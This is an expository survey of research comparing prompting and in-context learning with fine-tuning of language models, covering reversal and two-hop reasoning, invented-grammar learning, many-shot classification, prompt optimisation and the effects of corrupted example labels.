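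Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Latent learning* by training transformers from scratch on a larger hierarchy of the same kind. The transformers handled reversals fairly well when such associations were strong, but did worse when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, which gave all the options similar associations.

Another experiment in *Latent learning* used isolated facts, which offer no such indirect route. The training data had 20,000 relations in one direction and the reversals of all but 200. The model scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, so seeing the other 19,800 had not taught it to reverse the remaining facts when they were stored only in its weights. It could reverse a fact when the original was in its context.

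This ability to use the context also depended on training. Some training sequences stated a relation both ways, one after the other. A model trained without these sequences got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right, even with the relevant fact in its context. Berglund and colleagues note that ordinary text often states a fact in both orders within one document. This may be how large language models learn to reverse facts in their context.

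The category holdouts are harder to explain. They need much the same reasoning as the syllogisms, but the training data contains fewer other facts about the category. Some of the prompt's success on syllogisms may therefore have come from association too.

The way Lampinen and colleagues built the prompts may also have affected the results. For their largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model handled longer contexts worse and many facts appeared more than once. If they did this with the hierarchy, the prompt had about 275 documents instead of 2,200. A fact stated in five documents would then be missing from the prompt about half the time, since (7/8)⁵ is 0.51. This would affect the category holdouts most, because they depend on a single fact.

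### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference from its context but not from its weights, it can first draw the inference in context and then be trained on the result. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The simpler way is to give the model one sentence at a time and ask for statements that follow from it, with some examples in the prompt. From "trillips are taller than zax", the model should infer that "zax are shorter than trillips". The second way is to put the whole training set in the context, pick one document and ask for everything that follows from it in combination with the rest, which can link two facts from different documents. Lampinen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the original data plus the generated text.

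This brought fine-tuning close to the prompt's near-perfect score on the celebrities. It beat the prompt on the comparisons, the syllogisms overall and many of the hierarchy tests.

A model fine-tuned on conclusions drawn from a prompt can do better than a model answering from the prompt itself, because much more computation has been applied to the same facts. To answer a hierarchy question from the prompt, the model has to find two relevant sentences among hundreds of documents and combine them without writing anything down. When it generates training data, it can work on one document at a time and write out each step. After fine-tuning, it only has to recall a conclusion stated plainly in its training data, perhaps in several wordings. Fine-tuning may also make the nonsense words more familiar, as Lampinen and colleagues point out.

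Lampinen and colleagues also got better results when they split the augmented documents into single sentences. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the first sentence makes the second easy to predict. As in the film review example, the gradient on the correct word's score has size 1 − p, where p is the word's predicted probability. If the earlier sentence raises p from 0.20 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from 0.80 to 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from that word.

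Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found an extreme case of the gap between prompt context and fine-tuning. They wrote 75 invented news items with five questions on each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well when the news was in their context, but poorly after fine-tuning on it.

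Park and colleagues then had each model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its context. In mathematics and coding, fine-tuning on these questions and answers made the larger models almost as accurate as they were with the news in the prompt. Nearly all of this benefit disappeared when the training text put the news item before the questions, because the news made the answers easy to predict and left little to learn from them.

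### Results on other models

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning depends on how capable the model is. Lampinen and colleagues found that on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the prompt did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Park and colleagues' smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, also did poorly even with the news in the prompt. The larger models in both studies made better use of the prompt.

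Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time requiring the model to produce the answers itself. Putting the facts in the prompt again worked best. Fine-tuning still failed on the reversed celebrity facts, even with 16 attempts at each question. They had also trained the model to output names from the dataset at random to make sure it could produce every name, so the failure was not just a preference for certain names.

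They also found that training on inferences taught the model those particular conclusions but did not make it better at drawing new ones. They fine-tuned the model on two separate hierarchies and added inferences for only one. On the other, the augmented model did no better than one trained without any added inferences. A developer who uses this method therefore has to generate inferences for each new batch of facts and guess which kinds of inference people will need.

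Training the model to reason in writing before it answered worked better on the second hierarchy. With syllogisms, written reasoning did about as well as the prompt. With celebrities, the model went through the names it could recall and compared each person's description with the one in the question. Each check ran from name to description, the direction the model had learned. This method produced some correct answers, but far fewer than the prompt did, because the model often failed to recall the right name or made mistakes when checking.

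### Combining what is in the weights with other facts

Answering many questions requires combining two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included 450 sets of facts with answers to the combined question, so the models had many examples of the task.

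All four models could recall the separate facts. They did well on new questions that combined those facts when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. A token passes through the layers once, from first to last, so the layer that supplies "Hay" has to come before the layer that supplies Hay's birthplace. If the order were random, it would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the first kind of fact in its earlier layers and the second kind in later ones, but the model still failed.

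The models did succeed when both facts were in the same prompt or training document. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. After training on the sentence "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

Invented facts rule out contamination, but this last result suggests that they may make knowledge in the weights look less flexible than it is. Models seem to store what they learn in pretraining in a more usable form than facts they learn only in a short round of fine-tuning.

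In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can combine facts from its training with examples in its context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then gave the model a context containing a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked the model for its name. They call this inference out-of-context abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation.

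After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it already gave that name 49% of the time with no examples, so the replies account for only part of that figure. It did not identify Albatross reliably, and examples of Axolotl's behaviour made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

Even for Pangolin, it is unclear whether GPT-4o inferred that the assistant replies in German and then recalled which chatbot does so, or simply associated German text with the name.

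A second experiment gave somewhat better evidence that the descriptions had an effect. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. Half of the words in the model's replies began with vowels after four rounds if it had already trained on the descriptions, and after seven if it had not. But the model called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second round, so it isn't clear that it learned faster because it had recognised the character.

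### Learning an invented language

With an invented language, the model must learn a pattern from many strings instead of remembering separate facts. Ghosh and colleagues used this task to meet their three conditions for a fair comparison.

A grammar specifies the task. In the main grammar, the symbol A15 becomes either A11 A12 A10 or A12 A10 A11, with equal probability. A11 then becomes 65 or 645, A12 becomes 987 or 87, and A10 becomes 31 or 123, so A15 can produce 658731. A full string joins several pieces like this and has about 49 digits on average. The model receives only the strings, without instructions, so the wording of the task can't affect the results.

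Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning and prompting the same example strings, numbering from 1 to 1,024, to make resources equal. They tested 18 open base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They compared fine-tuning at its best epoch with prompting at its best number of example repetitions, though repeating the examples made prompting worse.

For a comparable score, they checked whether the model gives new grammatical strings a lower loss than strings with one small error. For instance, changing 658731 to 658732 breaks the rules, which never allow a 2 after a 3. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

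Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language. All 18 models scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Scores from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the context, the most that every model could fit, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Larger or newer models weren't always better. For example, Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B.

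With the same number of strings, fine-tuning outperformed prompting in most models, and the gap widened as the number increased. Prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. A longer context would not necessarily have helped prompting. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B can fit more than 1,500 strings in context, but they stopped improving well before that, and their loss rose again near the limit.

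The choice of tokens had a large effect on prompting but little effect on fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar and replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data. When prompted, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst with the rare tokens, but it still did well with them after fine-tuning. This agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found when they gave the celebrities nonsense names. Prompting has to rely on the representations a model already has, while fine-tuning can change them.

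For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues taught the models one language and tested them on five others. The first changes a single rule, so that 123 becomes 132, and each later language changes one more rule than the one before. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

This tie is weak evidence about which method is better at drawing inferences. Nothing in the training strings suggests that 123 will become 132, so even a model that had learned the original language perfectly would have no basis for accepting the new one. On MNLI, which uses real sentences, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better out of distribution too, as Mosbach and colleagues had.

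### How both results can be right

Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting usually generalises better than fine-tuning, while Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning does better than prompting in distribution and no worse out of distribution. These results are compatible because the model has to do different things with its data in the two studies.

In the language experiments, the model learns to predict the next digit in a string, and the test measures how well it does this on new strings. Each string provides evidence about the same small set of rules. The main grammar has 20 rules that involve a choice, and every string uses at least 23 such choices, so 512 strings give the model more than 11,000 chances to learn those rules. Fine-tuning is well suited to this task because each update improves predictions that the model will need again.

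In the reversal experiments, the test requires a prediction that the model was never trained to make. The model may have seen 30 paraphrases of a fact, but they all state it in the same direction, so more of them wouldn't help. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can read it when answering and use whatever it learned in pretraining about reversing and combining statements.

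Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that lies between these two cases. They invented a procedure that resembles taking a derivative in calculus, in which sin becomes "meep" and bˣ becomes xᵇ. They then tested the model on combinations of rules that it had not seen together. Prompting was generally better with few examples but hardly improved as they added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. So fine-tuning gains more from extra data when a rule applies to every example than it does with reversed facts.

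Differences between the models may also have contributed. Ghosh and colleagues used base models of at most 13 billion weights, while Lampinen and colleagues used a commercial model that handles long contexts well. Ghosh and colleagues argue that larger models wouldn't change their main finding, because both fine-tuning and prompting should improve with size. But fine-tuning already scores above 0.99 with enough strings, so it has almost no room to improve. With a stronger model, prompting could therefore close most of the gap, though it could hardly move far ahead on this test.

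## Experiments on labelled tasks, from a few examples to thousands

The same disagreement arose earlier over ordinary labelled data. Awadalla and colleagues (2022) reported that prompting coped better than fine-tuning when test questions differed in kind from the examples. Si and colleagues (2023) reported the same, but they compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa, a much smaller model that was given far more data. Awadalla and colleagues also argued that making a model larger does little for fine-tuning, but they tested no model with more than 1.5 billion weights.

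### The same sixteen examples for both methods

Mosbach and colleagues removed these differences. They gave seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 examples each, either in the prompt or as training data. Two of their datasets, MNLI and RTE, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, is used to detect models that only compare words. Such a model would wrongly conclude that "The driver thanked the nurse" follows from "The nurse thanked the driver".

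Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on test data from the same distribution as their examples. The largest model, with examples in the prompt, averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. Most prompted models did no better on HANS than always choosing the more common answer. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points at 13 billion with RTE examples, and by 9 and 8 points with MNLI examples.

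The advantage that earlier work claimed for prompting over fine-tuning seems to come from comparing models of different sizes. The largest prompted OPT model scores 11 points higher on RTE than the smallest fine-tuned one.

Mosbach and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion weights, but that result depends on how they chose when to stop training. When they kept the version that scored best in distribution, the methods tied on MNLI and prompting was 2 points ahead on RTE. Fine-tuning did better when they chose the version with the best HANS score. Choosing this way is somewhat realistic, because 50 labelled examples from HANS were enough to identify the good versions. A developer who expects restaurant reviews could label 50 of them to choose a version.

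The evidence is also narrow. On a third dataset, of paraphrases, only 10 of 70 models did better than always giving the most common answer, so the conclusion depends on the two entailment datasets. In a repeat on RTE with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did better at most sizes, by up to 8 points. Neither model family uses prompts well by current standards. The experiments do show that fine-tuned models can generalise out of distribution, which the earlier work had put in doubt.

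A more recent comparison with 16 examples also found little difference between prompting and training. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on six small tasks, such as giving a country's capital or doubling a number. Prompting averaged 89.3%, and four ways of training on the same examples averaged 86.5–88.2%.

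These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. Training did better on doubling, with about 99% against 81% for prompting, but prompting did better on capitals, with 97% against 87–89%. Doubling follows one rule, which the model can learn from 16 examples. Learning 16 capitals doesn't reveal any others, so the examples can only show the model which of its existing knowledge to use, and a prompt seems to do this with less damage. Prompting also held up better when Skianis and Likas reworded the test as questions and answers, still scoring 89% while a model with a trained rank-1 change fell to 48%.

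Their main subject was a newer method, in which a frontier model reads the 16 examples and edits the small model's weights directly, without gradient descent. When the frontier model could use only those examples as task data, the small model scored 85.8% after Gemini 4 Argon's edits and 81.0% after GPT-6 Astra's. The results could be very sensitive to wording. With edits by Claude Fable 5.1, which had been free to add its own examples, the small model's score fell from 88.5% to 13% on the reworded test.

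### From ten examples to thousands

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested what happens when a prompt can hold as many examples as a training set. They prompted versions of Llama-2-7B with context windows of up to 80,000 tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples from the same datasets. The five classification tasks had between 6 and 151 labels. In one of them, Banking-77, the model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 kinds of request.

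Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the prompted model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Much of this gain may come from the model seeing every label, because 10 examples leave out most of Banking-77's labels and 1,000 include about 13 for each.

With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fitted in the prompt. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

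These tasks are very different from those in the OPT experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Sixteen examples provide eight per label in a two-label task, but only about one for every ten labels in a 151-label task. Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned with a separate classification layer, whereas Mosbach and colleagues trained the model to predict the label as a word, which they found worked better. Bertsch and colleagues reduced the problem by starting their layer from the model's own weights for the label words, but the layer may still have made fine-tuning less effective.

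They think the gains come from the model finding examples similar to the query and following those examples' labels. They tested this with a search program that picked examples sharing words with each query. On Banking-77, one example chosen this way beat one random example by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a large random set already contains something similar. The original Llama-2, which can read only 4,000 tokens, reached 93.2% with chosen examples, while the 80,000-token version reached 88.1% with random ones.

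They also changed the model's attention so that each example could attend only to the first block of examples and a few nearby blocks, while the query could still attend to every example. Blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the normal accuracy on Banking-77. The model therefore doesn't need to relate distant examples to each other while it reads them. But it could still be combining information from hundreds of examples when it processes the query, so the test doesn't prove that it relies on a few similar ones.

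More examples do not always help. On Clinic-150, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early, and part of their gain came from giving fewer labels that weren't on the list. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512.

### Tasks where similar examples are not enough

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured how much different tasks depend on examples similar to the query. They recorded a model's accuracy after removing the 10% of examples least similar to the query, and again after removing the 10% most similar instead. They then divided the first accuracy by the second. For instance, if a model scores 80% in the first test and 60% in the second, the ratio is 1.33.

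Classification tasks had high ratios. Mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks had ratios near 1, and Zou and colleagues classed these as tasks that require learning from all the examples. They then tested 12 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On the tasks with high ratios, the best models maintained their performance up to 64,000 tokens. On the others, the performance of many models had already dropped sharply at 16,000 tokens, and only the Llama 3.1 and Gemini models maintained theirs at 32,000.

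The drop is real, but it doesn't establish that the model is "learning from all the examples". The ratio would also be 1 if the model made no use of the examples, because then it wouldn't matter which ones the researchers removed. This may have happened on some reasoning tasks, which barely improved with more examples, and the longer prompt may have been mostly a distraction there.

Translation showed no clear trend in Zou and colleagues' tests either, but examples can help when a language is rare in pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) covers translation from English into several such languages, including Efik, spoken in Nigeria. After Gemma 3 27B was trained with LoRA on 1,012 sentence pairs, adding pairs from the same set to the prompt still improved its translations into Efik, so the model had not learned everything it could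 from the pairs in training. However, the choice of model mattered more here than the choice of method, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with five examples than the trained Gemma did with 250.

### Teaching a base model to follow instructions

A base model tends to continue a request as if it were part of a document. Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that a prompt containing three well-written questions and answers, called URIAL, can make a base model reply like an assistant. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with fine-tuning. Its main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's replies to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

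Part of URIAL's success came from how the software picked tokens. When it always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the opening question with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. Adding examples improved scores up to about 30 examples. One carefully chosen extra example did as well as dozens of random ones, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61. The official instruction-tuned version, which had far more training, scored 8.27.

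Zhao and colleagues then used the same set of high-quality examples for both methods, with up to 250 in the prompt and up to 4,000 in training. On the opening question, Mistral-7B did equally well with either method up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting between 3 and 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30.

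The follow-up question gave a different result. The examples were all single exchanges, so a continued conversation was out of distribution. Fine-tuning on them still improved the follow-up replies, but adding enough of them to the prompt made these replies worse than the base model's. The prompt may have made the model predict that every conversation ends after one reply. Extending the three URIAL examples to two exchanges each raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, so changing the prompt could solve much of the problem.

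### Training with examples in the context

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at using examples in its prompt. One remedy is to include labelled examples in the training prompts. Training then raises p(y | c, x; θ) instead of p(y | x; θ), where c is the set of labelled examples, x is another question and y is its answer.

In *Contrast Matters* (2026), Malu, Malu and colleagues show that the result depends on how developers choose c. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to translate from English into four languages with up to five examples in the context. They then sorted the test results by how closely any example in the context resembled the sentence to translate.

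When the training examples were random, the models learned to translate but stopped using the context. Their accuracy hardly rose even when the context contained a near match, and in those cases they did worse than models trained with no examples. This makes sense because a random example rarely helps translate another sentence, so using the context does little to improve translations during training.

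When the training examples were always similar to the question, the models used close matches well but translated worse without them. They also copied more, which Malu and colleagues checked by shuffling the translations in the context so that none belonged to its sentence. These models were more likely to reproduce a translation attached to an unrelated sentence. Copying had often lowered the loss in training, so lowering it depended less on learning the task itself.

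The best results came from mixing contexts of random examples, contexts of similar examples, and contexts with one similar example among random ones, so that the models had to judge whether an example was relevant. Malu and colleagues also added some contexts containing a paraphrase of the question with the correct answer. Some of the test contexts also contained such paraphrases, so part of the improvement may come from practice with that format.

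### Classifying rows of numbers

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki tested in-context learning on tables by giving Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows of numbers and having it label new rows in a single pass, without tools or code. They compared it with eight standard classifiers trained on the same labelled rows, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels a new row based on the labels of the most similar ones.

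The first test checked whether Claude already knew the datasets. The prompt left out every labelled row of one class, and Claude then had to label rows of that class. A method that learns only from the rows in the prompt should score zero because it has never seen that label, and all eight classifiers did. But Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets, one on irises and one on breast cancer.

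The experiments ruled out four common explanations for poor results on tables:

- **Overlapping classes:** moving the classes completely apart barely helped.
- **The text format:** when Garnelo and Czarnecki added the answers as an extra column, Claude could find and copy it among as many as 60 others.
- **Long decimals:** rounding the numbers made no difference.
- **Too many rows to label at once:** splitting them into smaller requests made no difference either.

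The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 31 datasets with random mixtures of those columns, which let them vary the number of columns without choosing which information to keep. As the number grew, every standard classifier held steady or improved, but Claude got worse. With about 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than always choosing the most common label. The same happened with artificial data that had only two underlying dimensions, spread over up to 64 columns.

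On tables with two columns, Claude's answers matched those of methods that rely on nearby points up to 91.6% of the time. This fits the idea that a prompted model looks for similar examples. With 30 columns, it would have to combine 30 differences to judge how close two rows are, which could explain the failure. But none of 252 versions of standard classifiers matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers on wider tables, even with random errors added, so the cause remains unknown.

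The result concerns what a model can work out by reading a table once. A model that can run code could train a standard classifier instead. Garnelo and Czarnecki didn't fine-tune Claude, so their experiment shows a limit of prompting but not whether fine-tuning would overcome it.

### Improving the prompt automatically

The comparisons above mostly kept the prompt's wording fixed, while gradient descent adjusted the weights over many steps. A program can also improve a prompt over many steps. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short instruction and runs the model on a few training questions. Another language model reads the outputs, the scores and any comments from the grader, then writes a new instruction, which GEPA keeps if the score rises. GEPA also keeps any instruction that does best on at least one question, so that it doesn't spend the whole search refining a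 single idea.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the better answers more probable. They used Qwen3-8B on six tasks, with these scores:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
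| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five tasks, using at most 7,051 attempts per task compared with GRPO's 24,000. Its largest gains were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to write search queries and an instruction can describe a good query. It is harder to write an instruction that makes a model better at competition mathematics.

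GEPA could use written comments while GRPO received only a score, so the comparison was not matched. GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests its training was too short or poorly tuned for those tasks.

Later work by some of the same researchers is less favourable to prompts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports running reinforcement learning until it levelled off or reached 1,500 steps, and concludes that better prompts alone typically can't match it. Alternating between improving the prompt and training the weights worked better than doing either alone. When the resulting prompt and weights were tested separately on a hard version of HoVer, the model scored 10.6% with only the new prompt and 11.6% with only the new weights, compared with 21.2% with both. The 11.6% understates what training can do alone, since those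 weights had learned to work with the prompt. In mathematics, almost all the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this partly to a starting model that followed instructions poorly.

Improving a prompt also takes a minimum amount of trial and error. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA on the main test model returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged after 250 calls. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs returned it unchanged. BudgetAPO, a method designed for small budgets, averaged 65.9% across seven budgets, against 61.0% for GEPA.

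Unlike trained weights, an improved prompt has the practical advantage that it can be moved to another model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts they had developed on Qwen3-8B, and its average score rose by 9 points.

### Data, task and cost per query

The number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes the better choice varies. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it was about 50 for one model and at least 2,000 for another of similar size. With a few dozen examples and a capable model, prompting is usually at least as good and much quicker to set up. Fine-tuning benefits more than prompting from additional data, especially when every example follows the same rules, as in Ghosh and colleagues' invented languages. When there are many labels and few examples of each, a prompt with examples similar to the query is hard to beat.

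The computation required can reverse the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose the developer from the film review example now has 1,000 labelled reviews of 100 tokens each. Putting them all in the prompt adds 100,000 tokens to every call. Fine-tuning on them for ten epochs processes a million tokens in total, but only has to be done once. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the training run uses about as much as 30 calls with the full prompt.

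Caching the examples' activations avoids most of the repeated reading, but the model still has to attend to 100,000 earlier tokens for each new review. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000, even if the accuracy is similar. For a company with many small tasks, however, running one shared model with a different prompt for each task can be cheaper than running many fine-tuned ones.

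The developer could also shorten the prompt. Twenty reviews similar to the new one would add only 2,000 tokens, but they couldn't be cached in advance because each call would use a different set. A written instruction may be even shorter. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, a program that selects examples as well as instructions.

Prompting or fine-tuning a language model may not be worth the cost when the data are tables of numbers. In *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026), adding five examples to the prompt reduced the error modestly, and adding more hardly helped. A standard classifier trained on the same kind of data costs almost nothing per prediction.

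## What happens when parts of the examples are changed or removed

The accuracy of a prompted model doesn't show what the model takes from its examples. Each example carries several kinds of information: what the inputs look like, which labels are allowed, how a label follows an input, and which label goes with which input. Researchers can corrupt one of these and leave the others alone. Here is a short film review prompt in five versions:

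| Version | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A joy throughout. Label: positive | I wanted a refund. Label: negative | Warm and clever. Label: positive | Dull and too long. Label: negative |
| Random labels | A joy throughout. Label: negative | I wanted a refund. Label: negative | Warm and clever. Label: positive | Dull and too long. Label: positive |
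| Flipped labels | A joy throughout. Label: negative | I wanted a refund. Label: positive | Warm and clever. Label: negative | Dull and too long. Label: positive |
| Unrelated inputs | The train leaves at noon. Label: positive | Add two cups of flour. Label: negative | Parliament met on Monday. Label: positive | The bridge has four lanes. Label: negative |
| Format removed | A joy throughout. | I wanted a refund. | Warm and clever. | Dull and too long. |

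Every version ends with the same new review, "The cast is superb", for the model to label. The intact prompt gives the baseline. Random labels, which are correct in two of the four examples here, test whether the model uses the match between reviews and labels. Flipped labels are always wrong but consistent, so they test whether the model follows the rule in the prompt or the ordinary meaning of the words. Unrelated inputs test whether film reviews in particular help. The last version keeps the reviews but removes the pattern of a review followed by a label.

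### Random labels cost little on average

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested such changes in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used 26 datasets and six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. They ran each model with both a direct method, which compares the probability of each label given the review, and a channel method, which compares the probability of the review given each label.

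Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Removing the examples altogether generally lowered it much more. Even prompts in which every label was wrong kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct examples in three of the four cases that Min and colleagues examined. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10%.

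Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the real inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which never has to produce a label. When Min and colleagues removed the format by listing only the inputs or only the labels, performance was about the same as with no examples.

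These results suggest that a developer with unlabelled film reviews could label them at random and still get most of the benefit of a few-shot prompt.

### Large differences between datasets

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the average hides large effects. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the prompt, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, y:

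y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets it averaged about 0.31 with the direct method, so each additional 1% of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. In a task with two labels, random labels are wrong half the time, so they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The sensitivity reached 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 80 points. On a few datasets it was slightly negative.

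Several choices in Min and colleagues' experiments made the effect of wrong labels look small. Half of their results used the channel method, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. Some of their tasks were also too hard for the models. Yoo and colleagues found that where sensitivity was below 0.1, the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

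Part of the hate speech result may come from having unequal numbers of examples for each label. If most examples carry one label, corrupting the labels also changes how common each one is in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on unbalanced datasets, including the hate speech one, but with balanced examples in the prompt. The average sensitivity was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

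Accuracy can also stay the same when the model's confidence changes. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label. On film reviews, random labels lowered it by 0.51 for LLaMA-2 70B, which is like multiplying the correct label's probability by 0.6. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.54, the correct label is still the more probable of two, so accuracy doesn't change. LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks tested. The damage grew with the number of examples, which Min and colleagues had mostly held at 16.

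### Recognising a task and learning one

Both sets of results make sense if models use examples in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, then relies on what it learned in pretraining to perform it. Film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. Formally, the prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change it. This fits the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because random labels remove the correct pairings as a clue to the task but leave the inputs, the label words and the format.

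In task learning, the model uses the pairs to work out a mapping it did not already have, so wrong labels should seriously hurt its performance.

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by comparing three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets. The first used correct labels. The second used random labels, which allow only recognition. The third replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt, and removed any description of the task, so a model had to learn what each symbol stood for from the example pairs to answer correctly.

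With random labels, accuracy beat guessing even in models of 350 million weights, but it hardly rose with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, large models improved steadily as examples were added, but small models did poorly however many they had. With 16 examples, GPT-3 and OPT-66B did about as well with numbers as with the real labels. The models and prompts in which Min and colleagues found that random labels had little effect were mostly ones where accuracy depends mainly on recognising the task.

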